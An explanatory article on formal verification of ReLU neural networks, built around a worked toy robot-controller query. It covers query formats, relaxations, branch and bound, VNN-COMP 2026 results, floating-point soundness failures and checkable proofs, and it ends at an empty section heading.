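# Verifying a single run of a neural network: queries, input bounds and sensor conditions

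## What a verification query asks and what the answers mean

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show how a trained neural network behaves over a whole set of inputs, not only on the examples someone has tried. It belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Engineers use it where a wrong output could cause harm, such as in a controller that steers a robot or directs an unmanned aircraft's turns. Researchers call the tools verifiers and have run a yearly competition for them since 2020.

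People usually check a network by running it on many inputs and looking at the outputs. The inputs are real numbers, so nobody can try them all, and Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) write in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on a new case. Earlier certification work ran an aircraft collision avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that even this could not prove a neural network free of faults. They built one of the first practical verifiers and tried it on ACAS Xu, a prototype set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision.

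### A ReLU network and one run of it

A feed-forward network sends numbers through a series of layers in one direction. The input layer holds the sensor values. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (its bias) and applies an activation function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. For each hidden layer i,

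v_i = ReLU(W_i v_{i−1} + b_i),

where v_i lists the values in the layer, W_i holds the weights and b_i the biases. The output layer computes its weighted sums and stops there, with no ReLU. Training fixes the weights, and from then on the network is an ordinary function N from input vectors to output vectors. One evaluation of that function is an invocation.

A toy controller is small enough to work by hand. Its inputs are the free distance in front of a robot, f, and the free distance to one side, s, both in metres:

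- h1 = ReLU(f + s − 0.5)
- h2 = ReLU(s − f)
- y = h1 − h2

The output y is the score for going forward minus the score for turning, so the robot goes forward when y is zero or more and turns when y is negative. If an obstacle is 16 centimetres ahead and 60 centimetres are free at the side, the first sum is 0.16 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.26 and the second is 0.6 − 0.16 = 0.44. Both are positive, so the ReLUs do not change them, y = −0.18, and the robot turns. At f = 0.185 and s = 0.2, the first sum is −0.115, which the ReLU replaces with zero. The second is 0.015, so y = −0.015, just low enough for the robot to turn. With 60 centimetres free both ahead and at the side, h1 = 0.7 and h2 = 0, so y = 0.7 and the robot goes forward.

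### The three parts of a query

A verification query covers a region of inputs at once, whereas a test checks a single input. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) write a query as ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where N is the network, the precondition P is a set of constraints on the input, and the postcondition Q is a set of constraints on the output. The verifier must determine whether there is an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold.

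For the toy controller, let P be 0.135 ≤ f ≤ 0.185 and 0.2 ≤ s ≤ 1, and let Q be y ≥ 0. The query is whether the network can still choose to go forward when an obstacle is right in front of the robot and there is some room at the side. The limits come from *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022), which used them for the Turtlebot, a small research robot that measures its distance to obstacles with laser beams (lidar).

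Many verifiers read queries in a shared format, VNN-LIB. Apart from an opening line with the version number, the toy query looks like this in the current version:

```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.135))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.185))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 0.0))
```

Here X[0] is f and X[1] is s, and the network is in a separate file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the format an exact meaning, under which a query is satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes every assertion true, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

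Q describes the unwanted behaviour because the engineer's claim covers every input that satisfies P. With R as the wanted behaviour, here y < 0, the claim is that R(N(x)) holds for every x that satisfies P. This claim fails exactly when some x satisfies P but its output violates R. The engineer therefore sets Q to "not R", and the verifier searches for such an x. If Q were y < 0 instead, the verifier could return the input f = 0.16, s = 0.6 and stop, and the engineer would learn only that the robot turns for at least one input.

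Sources differ on whether Q describes the wanted behaviour or its violation. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Q is the wanted behaviour, and in Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the postcondition is also what should be true. The annual competition's rules instead treat each specification as the definition of a counterexample, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Anyone moving a property from a textbook to a tool therefore has to negate it.

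### SAT and UNSAT

A verifier that finishes answers SAT or UNSAT. SAT means that some input satisfies P and Q, and the verifier returns such an input. UNSAT means that no input does.

If the toy query came back SAT, the engineer would get a pair of distances at which the network goes forward with an obstacle at most 18.5 centimetres ahead. That pair is a counterexample. The engineer can feed it to the network, watch the mistake happen, and then retrain the network or add a rule that overrides it. If the query came back UNSAT, every pair of distances in the box would make the network turn. There are infinitely many such pairs, and Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, see in this the important difference from testing and simulation. The two hand-computed inputs inside the box gave −0.18 and −0.015, which is reassuring but settles nothing about the points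 between them; for that, someone has to reason about both ReLUs over the whole box. The third input, with y = 0.7, has no bearing on the matter because P excludes it. (If the limits in P contradict one another, no input satisfies them and the answer is UNSAT for any network at all, so a typing error can look like a proof.)

A SAT answer is much easier to check than an UNSAT one, because anyone can run the network on the returned input. An UNSAT answer comes with no such example, so the engineer has to trust the verifier or demand a proof that another program can check. For this reason, when two tools disagree, the competition rules put the burden of proof on the one that answered SAT. In 2026 the organisers ran each returned input through a fixed software set-up, and let the input overturn another tool's UNSAT only if it met the input and output constraints with no tolerance. Tools lost 150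 points for a wrong answer and gained 10 for a right one.

Amir and colleagues compared a verifier with a gradient attack, a search that takes less compute but can miss violations. They trained 780 networks to steer the Turtlebot and ran three collision queries on each, 2,340 in all. The verifier returned SAT for 2,126 queries and UNSAT for the other 214. The gradient attack, which starts from one input and changes it step by step towards the unwanted output, found 1,421 violations, about two thirds as many as the verifier found. When the attack found no violation, it could not establish whether one existed.

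A correct SAT establishes that Q can happen, which is not always a fault in the network. People have to decide whether Q fairly describes bad behaviour. One ACAS Xu property required that, with a slow intruder far away, "clear of conflict" (the advice to carry on as before) should never get the worst score. Katz and colleagues got SAT on 35 networks, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. For another property, the SAT counterexample confirmed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table it was to replace, and the network needed retraining.

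### Writing "the network picks this action" as inequalities

Controllers of this kind usually have one output per action and take the action with the best score. The Turtlebot networks have three outputs, y0 for forward, y1 for left and y2 for right, and the highest score is best. "The network picks forward" therefore means y0 > y1 and y0 > y2, which are two linear inequalities. The toy controller needs only one inequality because its y is already a difference of scores. In ACAS Xu, the lowest of five scores is best, so "the network advises clear of conflict" takes four inequalities: the score for clear of conflict must be lower than the scores for weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

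Small changes to these inequalities change what the answer means. Amir and colleagues counted a collision only if the network scored forward above the other actions by a margin of 0.042, 1.904 or 4.821, depending on how they had trained it. The margin makes a SAT more convincing but an UNSAT weaker, since the network could still choose forward by a smaller amount.

Negating a property often introduces an "or". For example, one ACAS Xu property requires the network to advise "strong right" if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The network violates this property when any of the other four scores is lower than the score for strong right. Marabou, the verifier used in both the Turtlebot study and that of Kazak and colleagues, takes P and Q as lists of linear constraints that must all hold, so it cannot express this "or" in one query. The engineer therefore writes four queries,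 each with the same P and one of the four inequalities. The property is proved if all four queries return UNSAT and refuted if any returns SAT.

An "or" in P also leads to separate queries. Another property covers distant intruders anywhere except in a wedge ahead of the aircraft, so the angle, in radians, lies either between 0.7 and π or between −π and −0.7, which gives two boxes. The wanted advice is clear of conflict, and checking it against the four other possible advisories in each box takes eight queries. Negation can instead reduce the number of queries. If the wanted behaviour is "weak left or clear of conflict", a violation means that one of the remaining three scores is lower than both of theirs, which takes three queries of two inequalities each.

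To avoid the splitting by hand, one can write "or" directly in VNN-LIB or build it into the network, as Elboher and colleagues do. To express "y2 > y1 or y2 > y3", they add the neurons t1 = ReLU(y2 − y1) and t2 = ReLU(y2 − y3) and a new output z = t1 + t2, which is positive exactly when at least one of the inequalities holds.

### A box around one input, or a whole situation

Much of the literature uses local queries. The engineer takes one recorded input x0 and lets each coordinate vary by at most some small ε. The verifier then searches this box for a point where the network chooses a different output. If there is none, the network is locally robust at x0. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network this way at five input points, using five box sizes. Around the first point, the verifier found a changed advisory within a distance of 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025, so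 the advisory starts to change somewhere between those distances.

Local queries are popular partly because they can be written without knowing how the network should behave in general, only that its answer should not flip. But they prove little. A box with ε = 0.01 around the toy input f = 0.16, s = 0.6 covers one hundredth of the area of the toy query. UNSAT there would mean that a centimetre of error in either reading cannot change the decision, but it would leave open what happens at f = 0.18, s = 0.25. If the network is already wrong at x0, proving it robust there proves that it is wrong throughout the box around x0.

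In the toy query, by contrast, P is meant to describe a situation, an obstacle just ahead with room beside it, whatever the exact readings. Many of the ACAS Xu properties are like this. One covers every encounter in which the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft flies at no less than 1,145 feet per second. It requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay at or below 1,500. Reluplex proved this property for 41 of the 45 networks, in about 110 hours of computing, and timed out on the other four. Another property, whose P allowed an even wider range of encounters, concerned only one network, and Reluplex timed out on it.

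Whoever writes a query about situations must also know which situations matter and what the right response is. Albarghouthi agrees with those in the field who think that writing the specification is harder than verifying it. That seems right for controllers, where a proof about the wrong input bounds is of little use.

### One invocation or several

Each of these queries concerns one input and its output, but some properties involve more than one run. To show that a network is robust everywhere, and not just near x0, Katz and colleagues had to compare the outputs of two copies of the network on any two nearby inputs, which they managed only for small networks. Checking whether a Turtlebot can get stuck turning right and left forever involves successive runs. The first output helps determine the second input, so the query needs extra constraints to link the runs. VNN-LIB could not express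 several runs of one network until version 2.0.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never answers UNSAT when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers SAT or UNSAT correctly. An unsound verifier can certify an unsafe network. A sound but incomplete verifier does less harm. It may answer "unknown" or raise an alarm about a safe network, usually because it approximates the network to save time.

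Soundness alone is a weak guarantee. A program that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound, and the gradient attack is technically sound too, because it never answers UNSAT. Definitions vary slightly. Liu and colleagues list termination, the guarantee that the verifier finishes, as a separate requirement, while Katz and colleagues call a method sound only if its SAT answers are also correct.

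"Sound" and "complete" usually describe an algorithm that works with exact real numbers, but computers round. Katz and colleagues proved their method sound and complete on paper, then used floating-point arithmetic in the program for speed and acknowledged that this gave up the guarantee. The network also rounds when it runs on a device. Roy and colleagues make the choice explicit in the query. By writing "real" in the toy query above, its author permits the verifier to treat the network as a function on exact numbers, at the risk of an unsound answer. Rounding errors are tiny, so for the toy controller the risk matters only if y comes extremely close to zero somewhere in the box.

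## How a verifier decides a query about a ReLU network

We still need to answer the toy query of whether the network can go forward (y ≥ 0) for some f between 0.135 and 0.185 and some s between 0.2 and 1. A verifier can do this by computing an upper limit on y that holds over the whole box. If that limit is below zero, no input can satisfy Q and the answer is UNSAT.

### The toy query, step by step

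The cheapest method is interval propagation, which carries the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity through the network. Call the two sums inside the ReLUs z1 = f + s − 0.5 and z2 = s − f. Over the box:

- z1 runs from 0.135 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.165 to 0.185 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.685
- z2 runs from 0.2 − 0.185 = 0.015 to 1 − 0.135 = 0.865

The ReLUs turn these into 0 ≤ h1 ≤ 0.685 and 0.015 ≤ h2 ≤ 0.865. Since y = h1 − h2, it can be at most 0.685 − 0.015 = 0.670. This bound is correct but does not decide the query, because it does not rule out y ≥ 0. It is loose because interval propagation treats h1 and h2 as if they could vary independently, although h1 reaches 0.685 only when s = 1 and h2 falls to 0.015 only when s = 0.2.

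The intervals still show that z2 is never negative in the box, so the second ReLU leaves it unchanged and h2 is s − f. A ReLU is stable if its input keeps the same sign over the whole box. The first ReLU is undecided ("unstable" in the literature) because z1 can be negative or positive.

For an undecided ReLU, verifiers commonly use the triangle relaxation. Suppose z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The graph of h = ReLU(z) runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then climbs to (u, u). The relaxation replaces this bent line with the triangle that has the same three corners:

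h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Every true pair (z, h) lies in the triangle, so any limit that holds for the triangle also holds for the network. For h1, l = −0.165 and u = 0.685, which gives

h1 ≤ 0.685 (z1 + 0.165)/0.85 ≈ 0.806 (f + s − 0.335).

Subtracting h2 = s − f gives a limit on the output:

y ≤ 0.806 (f + s − 0.335) − (s − f) ≈ 1.806 f − 0.194 s − 0.270.

The right-hand side is largest when f is as large and s as small as the box allows. At f = 0.185 and s = 0.2, it equals 0.334 − 0.039 − 0.270 = 0.025. This bound is much tighter than 0.670, but it is still above zero, so the verifier cannot answer UNSAT. It cannot answer SAT either, because the actual network gives y = −0.015 at this corner. There z1 is −0.115, so the network's h1 is 0, but the triangle allows values up to 0.040.

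The remaining step is to split the undecided ReLU into its two cases.

- **Active (z1 ≥ 0).** Here h1 = f + s − 0.5, so y = (f + s − 0.5) − (s − f) = 2f − 0.5. Since f ≤ 0.185, y ≤ −0.13.
- **Inactive (z1 ≤ 0).** Here h1 = 0, so y = f − s. Since f ≤ 0.185 and s ≥ 0.2, y ≤ −0.015.

Every input in the box falls into one of these two cases, and y is negative in both. The query is therefore UNSAT, which means the network turns for every pair of distances in the box. The figure −0.015 is exact, because y equals it at the corner f = 0.185, s = 0.2.

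A verifier can split the box instead of the ReLU. If it cuts the box at s = 0.3, the first ReLU is inactive throughout the lower part, and y ≤ −0.015 there. In the upper part, the triangle is now tight enough to give y ≤ −0.069, which finishes the proof. A cut at s = 0.4 would not finish it, because the triangle for the lower part would only give y ≤ 0.002. Choosing where to split is much of the skill in building a fast verifier.

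### Reluplex, integer programming, and branch and bound

One undecided ReLU gives two cases, and k of them can give 2^k. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so in principle it could have about 2 × 10^90 cases. Practical methods differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of these cases.

Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, extends simplex, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. It adjusts these values while maintaining the equations, until every value is within its limits or it finds a violated limit that no adjustment can fix. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, z for its input and h for its output, and allows their trial values to temporarily violate h = ReLU(z). It then repairs the violated ReLUs one at a time by changing z or h.

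On the toy query, Reluplex might arrive at f = 0.185, s = 0.2, z1 = −0.115, h1 = 0.015, h2 = 0.015 and y = 0. These values satisfy every linear equation and every limit, but h1 should be 0 because z1 is negative. Setting h1 to 0 lowers y to −0.015, which violates y ≥ 0. Raising z1 to 0.015 instead means raising s to 0.33, which raises h2 to 0.145 and lowers y to −0.13. When repairs keep failing, Reluplex splits the ReLU into its two cases, and ordinary simplex shows that both are impossible. Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore many ReLUs, which shrank the search space by a factor of ten or more.

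Marabou, the verifier from the Turtlebot study, was developed from Reluplex. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes its search as a tree. Each split adds two branches, and simplex runs at every node. If simplex finds a contradiction at the end of every branch, the query is UNSAT. If it finds values that satisfy both the linear constraints and the ReLUs, the query is SAT. Marabou also keeps tightening the limits on the variables, since this can make a ReLU stable and avoid a split.

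Another approach hands the whole query to a commercial optimiser as a mixed-integer linear program, meaning a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU gets a switch a that must be 0 or 1, along with four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The inequalities force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. The optimiser then finds the largest possible y, which is −0.015 for the toy query. Optimisers usually start by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, in which case the inequalities describe exactly the earlier triangle. In the toy query, this first attempt gives y = 0.025 with a at about 0.06. Since a is neither 0 nor 1, the optimiser has to try both values, which are the two cases in the hand proof.

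Most leading tools now use branch and bound with linear bound propagation, which repeats the hand calculation above on a large scale. For each neuron, they compute two linear functions of the inputs, one never below the neuron's value and one never above it, and carry these through the layers to the output. The right side of y ≤ 1.806 f − 0.194 s − 0.270 is one such function. Computing these functions takes only multiplications and additions, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for thousands of cases at once, whereas simplex is hard to run that way.

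If the limit is not good enough, the verifier splits a ReLU or the box and computes new limits for each part. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes each node of the resulting tree as a list of ReLUs, each fixed as active or inactive. The verifier can drop a node as soon as its limit rules out Q, even if all the other ReLUs are still undecided, so it can finish after checking far fewer than 2^k cases. The verifier also needs a rule for choosing the next ReLU to split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis* (2026) argues that the method's ability to handle large networks depends on that rule.

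The best-known tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, is named after two refinements. The upper side of the triangle is a single line, but *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains that any line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid for the lower side. The tool adjusts these slopes for all neurons by gradient ascent to make the limits as tight as it can. The β refinement adds the condition from a split, such as z1 ≥ 0, so that the limit has to hold only where that condition is true within the box. The toy query needed neither refinement, because h1 enters y with a plus sign (so only the upper line matters) and both cases worked out negative over the full box.

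None of this helps much when the answer is SAT, because a limit cannot produce a counterexample. Many tools therefore run a quick attack on the network first, and attempt a proof only if the attack finds no counterexample.

### Why the problem is hard, and harder for wide boxes

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding such queries is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method always finds a solution quickly. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all the others.

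A proposed solution can be checked quickly. If someone states which ReLUs are active, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and linear programming can quickly find an input that fits them or show that none exists. To show that the problem is hard, one can write a known hard problem as a network. This is usually 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is satisfied.

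Let each variable be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause "a or b or not c", the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when a and b are false and c is true, which is the only way to break the clause. It equals 0 for every other choice of true and false. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all such neurons, so with true or false inputs it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The second output rules out in-between values such as 0.5. It is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x, and each term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive between them. The query "is the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0?" is then SAT exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on 3-SAT.

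This result concerns the worst case. The competition includes 100 queries built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them in 2026.

An engineer can influence the number of undecided ReLUs, which depends heavily on the input bounds. Widening the bounds lowers l and raises u for the neurons they affect, so a stable ReLU can become undecided but never the reverse. It also makes the triangles larger. Looser limits in one layer loosen the limits in the next, so the effect builds up with depth.

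For example, in the toy network's small local box from the previous section, f = 0.16 and s = 0.6 with 0.01 either way, both ReLUs are stable and interval propagation alone gives y ≤ −0.14. In the full query, one ReLU is undecided, so the verifier has to split. If the engineer raised the upper limit on f from 0.185 to 0.21, the second ReLU would also become undecided, which makes four cases. In the case where both ReLUs are inactive, y is 0 and the robot goes forward, so the wider query is SAT, with f = 0.21 and s = 0.2 as a counterexample.

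One of the competition's benchmarks isolates the effect of undecided ReLUs. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites the network in an existing query so that it computes the same function but has more undecided ReLUs, which makes the query harder without changing its answer. The 2026 set had 120 queries, some original and some rewritten. Two tools solved all of them. PyRAT, which placed third overall, solved 94, although it had solved every standard ACAS Xu query.

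A query about a whole situation, such as "an obstacle just ahead with room beside it", needs a wider box than a query about one reading. The wider box leaves more ReLUs undecided, so the query usually takes more computation to settle.

### How far current tools reach

ACAS Xu allows verifiers to be compared over the longest period. In 2017 each query took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of its 186 ACAS Xu queries. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) solved them all, finding 139 UNSAT and 47 SAT. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 queries in the results. Faster hardware explains some of the speedup, but better limits and better splitting have probably mattered more.

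The table gives selected 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues, with the number of queries the best tool solved. The time limits for the CORA classifiers and VGGNet-16 are averages.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Queries | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 | 186 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 180 | 152 |
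| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet (image classifier) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 200 | 178 |
| VGGNet-16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 | 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a query is. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network here, and α,β-CROWN solved every query about it, but some of those queries let only a single pixel vary. ACAS Xu is much smaller, but its boxes cover large parts of the input space.

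In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. The competition has also grown. It had thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks in 2026, while *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks for the year before.

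A success rate of 94% is weak evidence that a tool will decide a new query, because the people who propose a benchmark also choose its difficulty. Some filter out queries that a simple method can solve, and others set time limits so short that only fast tools finish. One 2026 benchmark gives a better idea of the tools' limits. Its proposer trained six image classifiers with methods meant to make verification easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries with a time limit of 1,000 seconds. It timed out on 2,994 of them, about 5%, and on one network the rate was 14%. The competition used 60 of the queries, deliberately overrepresenting the hard ones, and the best tool solved 38.

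These results are encouraging for controllers with a handful of inputs and a few hundred ReLUs, such as those in the toy query and its real counterpart, the Turtlebot query. They are less encouraging for networks that process camera images and for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The competition's transformer benchmark uses image classifiers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved 123 of its 200 queries.

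Some researchers are trying to tighten the relaxation so that verifiers need fewer splits. The triangle is the best possible relaxation of a ReLU given only the range of z, but the range leaves out how z depends on the inputs. In the toy query, a relaxation that tracked f and s separately would give h1 = 0 at the corner f = 0.185, s = 0.2, and would prove y ≤ −0.015 without a split. In deeper networks, the larger loss of precision comes from relaxing each neuron separately, even though the neurons depend on the same inputs and cannot all be at their extremes together.

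α,β-CROWN deals with this by adding cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out false combinations of neuron values. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) instead relaxes groups of neurons jointly. Doing this for every group would be expensive, which is why a partial version is attractive. Tighter limits cost more time per node, so a better relaxation pays off only if it saves enough nodes.

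### When the answer is wrong for the program that runs

Most verifiers and most devices use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, so an UNSAT answer can be wrong in two ways. Rounding in the verifier may make the answer wrong even for the network computed in exact arithmetic. Or the answer may be right for that network but wrong for the program running on the device, because rounding changes the program's outputs.

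Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors alone can produce a false proof. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on image classifiers. First they dimmed an image to within one part in ten million of the brightness at which MIPVerify could no longer prove the network robust around it. They then used the verifier to find the image in the box closest to being misclassified. Finally they changed that image's pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 until rounding errors made the program misclassify it. The resulting image was still inside the box that MIPVerify had declared safe. The method worked for several ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, but each needed its own images because each rounds differently.

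The attack depends on an input where the network's output is very close to the decision threshold. In the toy query, y is always at least 0.015 below zero, a margin about a hundred thousand times larger than the rounding error expected from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on numbers of this size. An engineer can guard against ordinary rounding by having the verifier prove a stricter bound, such as y ≤ −0.001, instead of y < 0.

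A margin does not help against a network built to exploit rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 is so large that adding 1 has no effect, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0 instead of the 1 that 64-bit arithmetic gives. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built a neuron that computes this sum and connected it to a classifier of handwritten digits, so that the result switches the classifier between normal and wrong behaviour. One of their networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

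Three more networks were built so that their outputs depend on the order in which the computer adds up a neuron's inputs. That order can change with the hardware, the software library or the number of images processed together. On the same GPU with the same library, one network's accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in groups of ten.

Szász and colleagues then tested whether eight verifiers, in ten configurations, could detect the hidden behaviour. All ten configurations missed it in the network that reacts to precision. Among the networks that react to order, all ten detected it in the easiest, four in the next, and none in the hardest. Although the hardest network never misbehaved in the eight computing environments they tried, they argue that a safe verifier has to cover every order because nobody can list all those a complex system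 might use. That is a sensible demand when the network comes from an untrusted supplier, but a switch like this is very unlikely to arise by accident in a small controller that the engineer has trained.

The problem would disappear if the device computed exactly. Szász and colleagues show that interval propagation gives valid limits for the real program if it uses the same precision, rounding and order of addition. Matching these is feasible on a simple processor that always adds in the same order. *Spec2Weights* (2026) builds networks whose sums never need rounding, and gives a condition on the weights and inputs under which the 32-bit network equals the exact one, whatever the order of addition.

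Tolerances are another source of error. Numerical solvers usually accept a constraint as satisfied if it fails by a tiny amount, and the competition used to do the same when it checked counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues explain that this was a mistake because loosening a constraint changes the query. One tool could correctly prove UNSAT while another returned an input that satisfied only the loosened version. With a tolerance of 0.02 on y, for example, the toy query would be SAT. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance for overturning an UNSAT, but a tool still earned the points for a counterexample that missed the output constraints by at most 0.0001.

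Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In the main track in 2026, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, 14 from SuperSimple, 10 from ACT and one from α,β-CROWN. Agate had 955, largely because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. These counts include invalid counterexamples, which do little damage, as well as false proofs.

False proofs are harder to count, since they are detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or the benchmark's designers know the right answer. On the transformer benchmark, ACT answered UNSAT to all 200 queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove. It received full points because nobody produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had removed most queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. The score is therefore not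 enough to tell whether ACT has a better method for transformers or some of its proofs are false.

A much simpler mismatch arises when engineers compress a network to fit a small device, such as by storing each weight with fewer digits. The compressed network is a different function, so the proof for the original does not apply to it. Suppose compression changes the weight on s in the toy network's second neuron from 1 to 0.92, so that h2 = ReLU(0.92s − f). At f = 0.185 and s = 0.2, the sum is 0.184 − 0.185 = −0.001, so h2 = 0. Since h1 is also 0, y = 0 and the robot goes forward. The query was UNSAT for the original network but is SAT for the compressed one.

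The remedy is to verify the compressed network itself. That can remove the rounding problem, because a network that uses only whole numbers computes exactly. But tools have been used less on such networks. The competition has a benchmark of extremely compressed traffic-sign classifiers, with most or all weights reduced to +1 or −1. In 2026 the best tool found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, and no tool proved any query UNSAT. Alternatively, a verifier could treat each weight as a range that covers the compression error. NNV, another competing tool, has begun to support changes in the weights.

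### Proofs that another program can check

One way to address doubts about a verifier's code is to have it produce a proof that a smaller, simpler program checks. Isac and colleagues added proofs of UNSAT to Marabou, based on Farkas' lemma. According to the lemma, if a set of linear constraints has no solution, one can multiply the constraints by suitable numbers and add them to get an obvious contradiction, so the proof needs to record only those numbers.

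For the toy query, the proof is a tree with one split, into the cases where h1 is active and inactive. In the active case, the checker takes the equation y = h1 − h2, adds h1 = f + s − 0.5 and subtracts h2 = s − f, which gives y = 2f − 0.5. Together with f ≤ 0.185 and y ≥ 0, this implies 0 ≤ −0.13, which is false. The proof of this case consists of the multipliers applied to the three equations, 1, 1 and −1. In the inactive case, the checker takes the output equation with h1 = 0 and subtracts the equation for h2, which leads to 0 ≤ −0.015, also false. To justify using h2 = s − f, the proof also shows that s − f is at least 0.015 everywhere in the box. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every possibility and that the arithmetic is right.

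On ACAS Xu, the verifier produced these proofs for almost all queries, and producing them made verification 5.7% slower on average. Checking a proof usually took much less time than solving the query.

Harder queries tend to produce larger proofs, because every split adds to the proof and the number of splits can grow exponentially. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes methods for removing facts that the verifier derived but did not need. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

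Proofs also don't cover every case. Marabou's original mechanism handles ReLU and other functions made of straight pieces, but not smooth ones such as the sigmoid. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that verifiers have to turn off some optimisations when they produce proofs. These include abstraction, which replaces the network with a smaller one that includes all its behaviours. They propose to prove separately that the small network is safe and that it covers the original, but had not yet implemented or tested the idea. The competition does not require proofs of UNSAT, though its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

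The checker can have faults too. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Marabou's first checker was built into Marabou and used floating-point arithmetic, so some of the reasons to doubt the verifier also applied to the checker. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the underlying mathematics, including Farkas' lemma. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a format in which any verifier could write its proofs as exact fractions. A checker could then confirm them without rounding or trusting the verifier.

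Proving that the verifier's code is correct is also possible, and would make a separate proof for each query unnecessary. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for the part of the VeRAPAk verifier that divides up the input space. The proof does not cover the interchangeable routines that decide each piece, which do most of the difficult numerical work. For a whole modern verifier, with GPU code and frequent changes, checking individual answers looks more practical.

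A correct proof applies only to the network and arithmetic it describes. If the query defines the network over exact real numbers, a checker would rightly accept a proof about one of the networks that Szász and colleagues built, but a device running that network in 32-bit arithmetic could still get nearly every image wrong. The engineer has to make sure that the query contains the same weights as the device, and that the device's rounding error stays smaller than the margin in the proof.

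## Choosing bounds for a lidar robot facing an obstacle

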